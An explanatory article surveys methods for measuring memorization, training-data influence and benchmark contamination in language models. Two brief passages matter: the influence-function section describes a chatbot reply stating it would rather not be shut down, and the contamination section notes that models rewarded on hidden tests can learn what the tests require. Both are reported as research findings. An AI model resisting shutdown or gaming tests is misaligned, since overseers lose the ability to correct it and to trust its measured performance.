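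If the developer shuffled the data at random, the order is unrelated to how famous, old or predictable a text is. A model that isn't derived from that training run should therefore show no correlation with that order beyond chance. This makes the false-positive rate exact, which is rare among the methods covered so far.

The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. With *n* sequences, chance alone produces correlations of around 1/√*n*, so a correlation of 0.01 could easily be chance with 10,000 sequences but is ten times the level expected from chance with a million. Kuditipudi and colleagues used up to a million sequences of 64 tokens. They needed only about a tenth as many sequences when they subtracted the log probability from an unrelated model, which removes much of the variation in how predictable the texts are.

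They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was at most 1 in 100 million. They could still detect the order of the first pass in an OLMo model that had since trained on another 544 billion tokens. They also found very strong evidence that one widely used Pythia model had trained on the Pile with its duplicates left in, although the model's documentation says the developers removed them. Even for an open-data model, it can be worth checking that the published corpus is the one it trained on.

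These results are strong evidence that pretraining leaves lasting traces of when a model was trained on particular texts, including texts from long before the end of training. They don't measure how much training on a text affects the model. For example, a text that the model never forgets would add nothing to the correlation, because its probability would be the same wherever it appeared in the training order. The correlation is also far too weak to show whether the model was trained on any one text.

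The original report on Pythia had seemed to rule out such a trace, because it found that sequences the models had memorized word for word were spread evenly over training. Potts, who worked on the correlation test, thinks this strict criterion hid the effect of order. A model can improve on a text and still be unable to recite it. In a plot he shows, the loss of OLMo 2 7B on a text falls from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps of a single exposure, then rises back to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175 steps.

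### Planting text a known number of times

Unlike these two methods, *Hubble*, a set of open models by Wei, Godbole and colleagues, lets researchers control which text a model trains on and how often. It does this with planted text, which researchers insert into a corpus a known number of times. The eight main models form four pairs, each with a standard model trained on ordinary web text and a perturbed model trained on the same text plus planted book passages, biographies, test questions and other material. There is one pair for each combination of size (1 billion or 8 billion weights) and corpus (100 billion or 500 billion tokens).

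Wei and colleagues randomly assigned most of the planted texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed 7,540 corpus documents that matched the planted texts, so that the counts would be accurate. Including all copies, the planted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

The main comparison is between texts that appear different numbers of times in the same model's training data, whereas retraining experiments compare many models on one text. Without the extra training runs, this design has to assume that the groups of texts with different numbers of copies are alike on average. Randomly assigning texts to the groups justifies this assumption if the groups are large. Like difference-in-differences, the design estimates an average effect, not the effect of each text.

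With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion on nearly all of the tests. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. The results show that more surrounding text weakens memorization, but other factors might matter too. A text with 64 copies in the larger corpus is about as frequent as one with 16 copies in the smaller corpus (0.13 and 0.16 copies per billion tokens). If only relative frequency mattered, the models should memorize the two about equally well.

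To study forgetting, Wei and colleagues trained more 1-billion-weight models in which the planted text appeared only in one half or one quarter of training. The final model had not memorized text planted only in the first quarter. Planting the text only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the copies evenly. These findings agree with the Pythia results and with the idea that a model keeps a fact only if the fact comes up again before the model has forgotten it. The complete loss of text from the first quarter is harder to reconcile with the lasting traces of training order, but their tests, such as recalling a biography, are much less sensitive than a correlation over a million sequences.

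Membership inference also worked much better on passages with more copies in the training data. On passages from little-read books, the simple loss attack on the largest perturbed model had an AUC of 0.539 for one copy, 0.732 for 16 and 0.996 for 64, where 0.5 is chance.

Researchers can separate the effect of a passage's frequency from that of its fame by planting text in the training data, which they cannot do with natural text. When the number of copies was equal, the 1-billion-weight model memorized passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well, and the 8-billion-weight model showed only minor differences. This suggests that fame has little effect on how well a model memorizes passages for a given number of copies. Fame may matter more for facts, which a model can also learn or guess from related text.

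Most planted copies are identical, while the web usually repeats a fact in different words. Wei and colleagues therefore also trained models on paraphrased biographies and could still extract personal details. This gives some support for using planted text to study facts, but all of these results are about text that researchers chose, so they can't show whether a model recalled a particular answer that was already in the corpus.

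### Running many experiments at once

Producing the *Hubble* models and results took 200,000 hours of graphics processor time. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reduced the computation needed per experiment by running ten experiments in one training run. They retrained a 1.5-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of the data. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, including one led by Bordt on how much planted test questions raise scores. All five gave results similar to the originals.

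In a new experiment that tested generalization directly, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of the training data with artificial school mathematics problems. The resulting model was much better at such problems than the original OLMo model. It was also slightly but significantly better at problems that needed more steps than any of the planted ones. It could not have copied these longer solutions from the planted text, so it must have learned something about the method.

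In another experiment, the researchers used a program to adjust how often invented facts appeared during training. Every 1,000 steps, it checked how likely the model was to produce the facts and updated their frequency. At the end, the model answered 25% of the questions about them correctly. A program like this could find how many repetitions a model needs to learn a fact, so that researchers don't have to guess in advance.

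The risk is that the experiments interfere. If one experiment plants mathematics problems and another tests how well models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, the first will change the result of the second. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution whether or not the others take place:

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \stackrel{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\} \cup T}$$

Here *Y*ᵢ is the outcome of experiment *i*, the superscript lists the experiments in the run, and *T* can be any set of the others.

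Testing every combination of the ten experiments would take 1,024 training runs. Instead, the researchers took a half-trained model, trained it for a few more steps with the data from one experiment, and measured the outcomes of all ten. They repeated this for each experiment, and then once with all the data together. To check that the test could detect interference, they applied it to standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on its harder companion, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant effects between the ten experiments.

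This is good evidence, though a few steps of extra training could miss interference that builds up over a full run. The test was also unsuitable for the experiment on verbatim memorization. Wei and colleagues checked for the same problem more directly by training three separate models, one with only the copyright material, one with only the privacy material and one with only the test-set material. Each matched the combined model on its own material. Bordt and Pawelczyk expect interference mainly when two experiments target similar behaviour or when one changes a large share of the data.

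A single run also can't show how much results vary between runs. Biderman and colleagues warn that even broad findings can depend on the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and often the order of its training data.

### Approximating the removal of a document

Influence functions need no additional training runs at all. They estimate how a finished model's output would change if a document had slightly more or less weight in the training data. For an answer with log probability *f* and a document *x* with loss *L*, the influence of the document on the answer is, up to a constant:

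$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x)$$

The gradient ∇*L*(*x*) measures how the document's loss changes when each weight changes slightly, and ∇*f* does the same for the answer's log probability. The Hessian *H* measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change.

Suppose a model has only one weight. Raising it slightly reduces the document's loss at a rate of 2 and raises the answer's log probability at a rate of 3, and the curvature is 4. The influence is −3 × (1/4) × (−2) = 1.5, so the document supports the answer. If the curvature were 8, the influence would be 0.75, because moving the weight would increase the loss on the rest of the training data more, so the document would change the weight less.

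A real model's Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For 52 billion weights, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to compute. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply the method to models of up to this size. They considered only the weights in the multilayer perceptron layers and searched only part of the pretraining data.

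One test used a chatbot's reply that it would rather not be shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. In a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passages included a scene with a spaceship's computer that doesn't want its crew to leave and one with a man dying of thirst in the desert.

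Grosse and colleagues found that larger models generally drew on text with a more abstract connection to the output. They also found that influence was usually spread over many passages, which suggests that typical outputs don't come from memorizing a handful of them. However, influence fell almost to zero when a training passage had the key phrases in the opposite order. A page that mentions Florence before Dante might therefore have little influence on an answer that mentions Dante first.

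### Answers and procedures

Ruis and colleagues used the same approximation to compare factual questions with simple math problems. Influential documents for the factual questions often contained the answer, while those for the math problems tended to show the procedure for solving them.

The clearest evidence that the models learned procedures is that the same documents influenced many problems of one type, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. If a model had memorized each solution separately, we would expect a different set of documents to influence each one. For factual questions, the documents' influence scores were mostly uncorrelated from one question to another. Ruis and colleagues also tested questions that looked like the mathematics problems but required no reasoning, and again mostly found no correlation. Similar wording therefore can't explain most of the result,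 although Ruis and colleagues think the formatting of the solution steps explains some of it.

The documents support this interpretation. For all 20 slope problems, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included some that gave the formula or implemented it in code. StackExchange documents were about ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the data overall.

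Ruis and colleagues could search only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, so the models may have memorized solutions from rare pages outside it. If the full corpus had 1 trillion tokens, the sample would contain 1 in 400 documents, and a page with ten copies in the corpus would be missing from the sample about 97.5% of the time. Ruis and colleagues reply that some worked steps were in the sample but had little influence, and that a model is unlikely to depend on rare pages for subtracting and multiplying small numbers. This is convincing for (7 − 4) × 7, but less so for competition problems such as the one about 2^24, whose solutions may appear on only a few pages.

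They also left out the fine-tuning data and treated the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, as fixed. Other research has found that some forms of reasoning take place in those layers. If mathematics depends on the attention layers more than recall does, the method would underestimate some documents' influence on mathematics in particular.

### How well influence scores match retraining

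The formula is accurate if the loss has a single lowest point, the curvature is positive in every direction, and training has reached that point. Lesci and colleagues point out that language models typically meet none of these conditions.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions for neural networks poorly predict the results of retraining. They interpret the scores as estimating only what would happen if one adjusted the finished model slightly. They therefore expect the scores to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of new internal mechanisms. This is a serious problem for distinguishing recall from the use of a learned method, because learning a method may involve such a reorganisation. The documents that caused a model to learn subtraction might have little influence on how the finished model subtracts.

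Tests of influence functions against actual training have had mixed results:

- Ruis and colleagues removed documents from a fine-tuning dataset according to their influence and retrained a 7-billion-weight model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. This supports the method, but for fine-tuning and not for pretraining.
- *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested them on several tasks designed for the purpose and found that they performed poorly in most settings.
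- *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, trained 270 small models with different groups of data removed to validate its use of influence functions. It cautions that this does not mean the scores predict how much retraining would change the model.
- Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained small models on controlled data to test whether influential examples have the properties they should. On average the examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question, and the share that were relevant depended on the task.

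Influence scores are therefore probably more reliable for comparing large groups of documents than for identifying the source of one answer. Ruis and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they found a difference between factual and mathematical questions, so errors that affect both types of question equally would not have produced that difference. To confirm it, researchers would need to remove the procedural documents from the pretraining data and retrain, which nobody has done for models of that size.

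### What is missing for a closed-data model

To use difference-in-differences to find out whether Qwen2.5 recalled the answer to the problem about 2^24, someone would need to know when, if ever, the model was trained on the problem, and have checkpoints from before and after. The test based on training order requires knowing that order, which normally only the developer does. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could publish the order for part of the data, such as Wikipedia, but this would only help establish where a model came from. Methods that rely on planting something in the training data can't be applied to a finished model.

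If a model's weights are open, outsiders can still compute influence scores for any documents they choose, using other text to approximate the curvature. But the scores estimate the effect of giving a document more weight in training, and a document can have such an effect even if the model was never trained on it. A forum page with the solution might score highly for Qwen's answer whether or not the page was in Qwen's training data.

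Outsiders can also extrapolate from open-data models. *Hubble* and Pythia suggest that a large model is more likely to have memorized a text that had many copies and appeared late in training. But outsiders usually don't know how many copies of a given text a closed-data model trained on, or when it saw them. The scale is also different. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest *Hubble* models, and nobody outside Meta can check the extrapolation by retraining it without the text.

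## Deciding when verbatim output is evidence of memorization

Someone who can't retrain a model can still examine its outputs. Reproducing a long passage word for word suggests that the passage was in the model's training data. But a model can also produce a passage that wasn't there, if the text is easy to predict or the prompt reveals it.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, use a deliberately absurd test to show that a model can output training text verbatim without having memorized it. They asked an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages included in its prompt. It succeeded with 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and with 70.6% of 3,000 passages from articles dated after the training data ended. A researcher who tested only the first group could have reported that the model had memorized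 most of Wikipedia.

They found the same problem in a published test that counts a sentence as memorized if a shorter prompt makes the model output it. Using a slightly relaxed version, they got positive results from Llama 2 13B for a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The prompt that produced Brunson's sentence contained several of its words.

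### Completing text after its removal from the training data

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether a model can complete a text verbatim after exact copies of it are removed from the training data. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, gave them the first 25 tokens of every training document, and checked whether they continued with exactly the next 25. A model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 sequences. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

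Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a few of these sequences, chosen at random, and found near-duplicates of every one, so the model may have seen close versions of many of the tens of thousands of passages it completed. They then tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of five tokens with one of the sequences. After this, the share fell to about 1%, and more of the remaining sequences followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which the model did more than reconstruct similar text or continue a recognisable pattern.

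The 40% therefore mostly reflects near-duplicates that remain when researchers remove only exact copies. The 1% is a better estimate of how often a model can complete such a sequence without having trained on a close copy. It may be somewhat low, because many five-token runs are ordinary phrases, and deleting everything around them probably removed a lot of unrelated text that would have helped the model complete predictable sequences.

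The type of text also matters. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-removal experiment with 1,000 sequences that an OLMo 2 model could complete. Their search for such sequences turned up many software licences and other boilerplate documents, which exist online in many slightly different versions.

### Separating memorized bits from general ability

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) also points out that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum, so its output alone doesn't prove memorization.

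They instead measure how much a model helps to compress a text. A compression program that uses the model's predictions needs about −log₂ *P* bits to store a text with probability *P*, so a text with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. To subtract what a good model would know anyway, Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model:

$$\text{mem}_U(x) \approx \log_2 \frac{\max\big(P_{\text{model}}(x),\, P_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

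They call this quantity unintended memorization. If a model gives the correct value of 2^100 a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.5, the unintended memorization is 0.85 bits. If the model gives someone's phone number a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it one in ten billion, the unintended memorization is about 33 bits.

Comparison with a reference model works less well for widely known facts. For real text, the reference model was larger than the model being measured and was trained on a much bigger collection that included all of that model's data. The reference model would also predict "Florence" as Dante's birthplace, so the measure would count a recalled "Florence" as general knowledge.

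Morris and colleagues also estimated how much a model can memorize in total by training small models, with up to about 7 million weights, on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain nothing to generalize from, so anything the model stores about them is memorization. As the datasets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per weight in a similar experiment with random labels, so the figure depends heavily on the setup.

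At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have memorized most of its training data. But models don't memorize all text equally. Raising the probability of a 50-token passage from 10⁻²¹ to almost 1 takes about 70 bits, so 29 billion bits would be enough for roughly 400 million such passages if the model stored nothing else. We can therefore infer very little from a model's total capacity about whether it memorized a particular text.

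### The conformal test, step by step

Cooper and colleagues reply that neither Liu's group nor Morris's removed near-duplicates from the text they treated as unseen, so the models may have memorized some of the supposed counterexamples. They also think it goes too far to conclude that verbatim output is unreliable evidence. In their view, it is good evidence if the model is much more likely to produce the passage than to produce similar passages it can't have memorized.

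The two sides partly agree about near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues found the near-duplicates and concluded that exact overlap is a poor way to define what was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues also count near-duplicates as part of the training data. But near-duplicates don't explain a model's ability to continue a list of Roman numerals, so a test must also allow for text that a model can predict without having memorized it.

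Cooper and colleagues do this with a conformal test, which judges a text by how its score ranks among the scores of comparable texts. It works as follows:

1. Choose the candidates, which are the texts to test for memorization.
2. Choose *N* non-member controls from the same kind of source, with the same format and length.
3. Score candidates and controls in exactly the same way, for example by the probability the model gives to the true ending after the true opening.
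4. Choose the highest acceptable false-positive rate α before looking at the scores. Sort the control scores from highest to lowest and use the *K*th as the threshold, where *K* is α(*N* + 1) rounded down.
5. Claim memorization only for candidates that score above the threshold. A tie doesn't count.

With 5,000 controls and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, α(*N* + 1) is 0.001 × 5,001 = 5.001, so *K* is 5 and the threshold is the fifth-highest control score.

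This works because a candidate the model never saw, if drawn in the same way as the unseen controls, is equally likely to have any rank among the 5,001 texts. It scores higher than the fifth-highest control only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. This holds however the scores are distributed.

The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 5,000 controls, the lowest possible rate is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%, which requires the candidate to beat every control. A rate of one in a million would take about a million controls.

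The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of controls. Any one set may have an unusually low fifth-highest score. For 95% of sets, the true false-positive rate of the resulting threshold lies between about 0.03% and 0.2%.

The rate applies to each candidate separately, so testing 5,000 unseen passages at 0.1% would produce about five false claims on average. To keep the chance of any false claim below 5%, a standard correction would allow at most 250 candidates with this many controls.

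### Short and long endings on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ends, and used 5,000 passages from articles dated 2024 as controls. Each passage had a 50-token opening and an ending of either 10 or 50 tokens.

They first used the most common measure, whether the model reproduces the ending exactly when it always outputs the most probable token. They then used the probability of the ending as the score, with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%.

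| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to pass at 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages that pass, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the first procedure flags text that the model can't have memorized. For 10-token endings, the procedure flags 7.54% of training passages, and the floor is about 24% of that rate. An experiment without controls would have counted the full 7.54% as memorized. For 50-token endings, the floor of 0.04% is an overestimate because it comes from one control that contained text from before the cutoff.

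When the score is a probability, the threshold for short endings is very high because the model can confidently predict many unseen 10-token endings. It almost never gives an unseen 50-token ending more than a tiny probability, so even one in 100,000 exceeds the threshold at that length. Short endings therefore look more memorized in the first row and less memorized in the last.

These results depend on how well the controls match the candidates, and the controls here are all newer. The same mismatch made membership inference on Wikipedia look better than it was. Suppose a candidate passage is about an election in 2022 and a control is about an election in 2024. The model may predict the candidate better because it was trained on many other articles about the 2022 election, even if the passage itself was not in its training data. The threshold would then be too low, and the true false-positive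 rate would be above 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this risk in general terms.

Reproducing a 10-token ending verbatim is probably weaker evidence of memorization than reproducing a 50-token one. Background knowledge can help a model predict a name or a result, but it is much less likely to determine the wording of 50 tokens in a row.

Control passages that were in the training data raise the threshold, which leads to an underestimate of memorization. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000 controls. Removing them increased the estimated memorization rate for 50-token endings from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate.

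Comparison texts that match the tested texts on average can still be a poor match for one of them. For example, a numbered list in Roman numerals would score higher than almost all ordinary Wikipedia prose, so the test would label it as memorized even if the model had never seen it. Someone testing such a list should compare it with other lists.

### Books by the same author

A court or an author may want to know how much of one book a model has memorized. There is then no population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues compared each of four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author. For example, they paired Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*.

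They divided both books into overlapping windows, each with a 50-token opening and a 50-token ending, and calculated the probability of every ending. They then removed passages in which the newer book quotes earlier text. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. They used the highest probability among the newer book's remaining endings as the threshold for the older book.

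The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. For comparison, 50 tokens with a probability of 0.38 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻²¹. The table shows how much of each older book lies in endings whose probability is above the book's threshold, and how much remains if the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

| Book | Above the threshold | Above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
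| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

For the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one ending scored above the threshold. The test therefore detected almost no memorization of the book, although it was in the training data.

This comparison has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because overlapping windows from one book are not independent samples. It also relies on a single control book, and a different one might have had a higher top score. But most of the flagged text in each of the three books remains flagged when the threshold is raised by a factor of 100,000, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

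### Memorized but practically impossible to reproduce

A passage can clear these thresholds and still never appear in practice. If a model produces a passage with probability *p* on each attempt, the probability that it appears at least once in *n* attempts is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For *p* = 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, they would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

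Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractably memorized only if it clears the calibrated threshold and the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts. For 100,000 attempts, the second condition requires a probability of at least about 0.00003 per attempt. Although 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* shows signs of memorization, only 12.3% meets this condition, or at least 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ.

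The 12.3% figure is relevant to whether users can obtain the text of a book, and the 68.5% figure to whether training on the book left a trace in the model.

### Discounting endings that are common anyway

The prior-aware metric of Tiwari and colleagues doesn't require any non-member controls. It compares how likely an ending is after its own opening with how likely it is after unrelated openings. For an opening *p* and an ending *s* from the training data, they count the sequence as memorized if both conditions hold:

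$$P(s \mid p) > m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

The first condition requires the model to produce the ending reasonably often. In the main experiments, the minimum probability *m* was 0.01 for four-token endings and 0.0001 for 50-token endings. The second condition requires the ending to be much more likely after this opening than in general. Its general probability, *P*(*s*), was estimated by averaging its probability after each of 5,000 random openings from the training data.

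Suppose a model gives "United States of America" a probability of 0.6 after "I live in the" and an average of 0.01 after random openings. The ratio is 60. If it gives an obscure product name a probability of 0.2 after its own opening and 0.0001 after random ones, the ratio is 2,000. The product name looks more memorized, although the model is less likely to produce it. (These numbers are invented.)

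Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization for 50 sequences, using the small models they had retrained. The correlation was 0.71, so the ratio accounts for about half of the variation in the counterfactual scores. They describe the ratio as a way to rank sequences, not as a replacement for retraining.

They then applied it to sequences from the training data of OPT and the first Llama models. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled as memorized failed the second condition. The failure rate was highest for four-token endings containing names, many of them names of countries, politicians and celebrities. About 40% failed in a set of 50-token endings where each opening and ending appeared together only once in the Pile.

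These percentages depend on *n*, which Tiwari and colleagues set to the average ratio for a group of sequences that are easy to predict. An average doesn't determine the false-positive rate. If five easy sequences have ratios of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 980, the average is 200 and one of the five exceeds it. If their ratios are 180, 190, 200, 210 and 220, the average is still 200 but two exceed it. The conformal test avoids this problem by using a rank instead of an average. Researchers could combine the two methods by using Tiwari and colleagues' ratio as the score in a conformal test.

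The methods differ more fundamentally in how they treat text that a model didn't memorize. The prior-aware metric relies on such text being likely after many unrelated openings. That is true of "United States of America" but not of an answer that the model works out. A model that can multiply will give "391" a high probability after "17 × 23 =" and a very low one after almost anything else. The ratio is large, so the metric would label the answer as memorized even if the model had calculated it. In a matched comparison, the controls would be multiplication problems that weren't in the model's training data. The model would give their answers high probabilities too, which would raise the threshold, and "391" would probably not exceed it.

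The prior-aware metric is therefore useful for filtering out common names and phrases, but it can't separate recall from reasoning. It has the advantage of not requiring known non-members, which can be hard to find. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as non-members, so Cooper and colleagues suggest comparing his stories with other mysteries or with English prose in general, and stating clearly that the match is looser. The prior-aware metric does require random openings that resemble the training data, and for a closed-data model these have to come from a public corpus. Tiwari and colleagues have also not adapted the method to post-trained models.

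### What it means when a text fails the test

Failing either test is not evidence of generalization. The model may have memorized the text in a way that this opening or this score doesn't reveal, or the controls may have set the threshold too high. For example, the model exactly reproduced only 0.74% of the 50-token Wikipedia endings, but when Cooper and colleagues scored the same endings by probability, the estimated memorization rate was 2.64%. Many endings therefore failed the first test but passed the second. A text can also fail because the model learned nothing from it, as seems true of most of *Killer Instinct*.

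Short answers are especially hard to test this way. The question of where Dante was born has a one-word answer, and a model may assign high probabilities to correct guesses about people it has never read about. The threshold could then be so close to 1 that even a perfectly recalled "Florence" would fail. The 7 in the problem about 2^24 is even harder to test, since the model may also have worked it out. Qwen's word-for-word completion of the question is better evidence because it is longer, and researchers can calibrate it against similar problems written after Qwen2.5 came out.

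## Detecting test questions in the training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. Benchmark contamination means that a model's training data contains some of these questions, their answers or close variants. Qwen2.5's completion of the MATH-500 problem about 2^24 is good evidence of contamination for one question. To judge a whole test score, researchers need to know how many questions were in the training data and in what form.

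### How test questions get in

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, describe several ways test questions can enter training data. Web crawlers collect the benchmark's files from the sites that host them, along with blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that discuss the questions. Fine-tuning datasets may contain similar questions and answers. Developers may also add test questions to get a higher score.

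Test questions can also enter the training data with their wording changed. People translate benchmarks into other languages, and developers use one model to write practice problems for another. If the first model has memorized test questions, some of the problems it writes may be reworded versions of them.

Reinforcement learning can leak a test even if the model never sees the test's text. Many programming tasks come with hidden tests, which are small programs that check the model's work. If developers train a model on such a task and reward it whenever the hidden tests pass, it can learn by trial and error what the tests require.

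These routes leave different traces. A copied file preserves the order of the questions, a forum post about one question doesn't, and a reward leaves no text in the corpus.

### Searching for copies

When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for runs of words from each test question, but this search will miss rephrased questions. One GSM8K problem asks how many bolts of fabric a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white. A practice problem about a curtain made from 2 rolls of red cloth and half as much yellow has the same solution and answer, 3. The two problems share no run of eight words, so an ordinary overlap search would not match them.

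Researchers can instead search by meaning, for example by having another model judge whether two questions are the same. They then have to decide how similar two questions must be to count as a match, as they do with documents when removing a group of them before retraining.

For closed-data models, Reddy and Karmakar used the web as a stand-in for the training data. They took 513 questions from MMLU, nine from each of its 57 subjects, and searched the web for the start of each one. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five result snippets contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This was true of 13.8% of the questions. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions.

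They describe the result as a lower bound on web exposure, which is reasonable because snippets show only part of a page. But it isn't a lower bound on contamination, because a developer may have filtered out the page, or someone may have posted it after the model's training ended.

### Testing whether a model prefers the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) presents a test that requires the probabilities a model assigns to text, but not its weights or training data. The test applies to exchangeable benchmarks, in which the order of the questions carries no information. A model trained on the benchmark's file may have partly memorized the published order, in which case it will assign that order a higher probability than shuffled versions. A model that was never trained on the benchmark should show no such systematic difference.

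In its simplest form, the test compares the probability of the published order with the probabilities of *r* random shuffles:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order}}{1 + r}$$

If the published order ranks above all 999 shuffles, *p* is 1/1,000. Without contamination, the published order is like any other random order, so it would rank first only once in 1,000 times. The false-positive rate is therefore known exactly, as it was for the conformal test. But this test needs no matching controls, because every shuffle contains the same questions. How easy or famous they are doesn't affect the result.

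Oren and colleagues report that the test can detect contamination in models with as few as 1.4 billion weights, in test sets of only 1,000 examples, and in datasets that appear only a few times in the training data. They used it on four popular public models and found little evidence of pervasive contamination.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) got a very different result with multilingual benchmarks. At a significance level of 0.001, it found contamination in every open model it tested except the base version of Gemma. The fine-tuned version of Gemma 7B showed contamination. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) compares base and fine-tuned versions to find out at which stage a benchmark entered the training data. Gemma's results suggest that the benchmarks entered during post-training, although the base model may also have had contamination too weak for the test to detect.

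Some of these positives may not be contamination. XQUAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each paragraph. If the published file keeps those questions together, any competent language model will assign that order a higher probability than a random one, because each question helps predict the next. The guarantee holds only if the shuffles keep such groups together.

The test also misses contamination that doesn't preserve the order of the questions. It wouldn't detect contamination if a developer shuffled the questions before training, or if each question appeared on a separate forum page in the training data. A positive result applies to the benchmark as a whole, so it doesn't identify which questions the model has memorized.

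### Letting a base model keep writing

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test that can identify individual questions. It requires a base model that anyone can run. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then disabled the settings that normally end a reply, so that the model kept writing after its answer. A base model usually continues with more questions in the same format. The researchers checked whether these were other questions from the same benchmark.

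They excluded the question in the prompt and the solved examples. A question counted as leaked only if it matched in full, along with all its answer options or accompanying text and the correct answer. For programming problems, the model also had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution. Matches could differ only in capitalization and spacing.

They tested four base models from Chinese companies on 20 benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of questions leaked for some of these benchmarks. HumanEval contains short Python problems, OpenBookQA has elementary science questions, and GPQA-Main has graduate science questions.

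| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| WinoGrande | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| MATH-500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After solving HumanEval's problem 66, ERNIE wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, with their solutions. ERNIE and MiMo both reproduced the typo "examble" from problem 67. The prompt contained no part of these problems, so it couldn't have given the answers away, which is the usual objection to completion tests.

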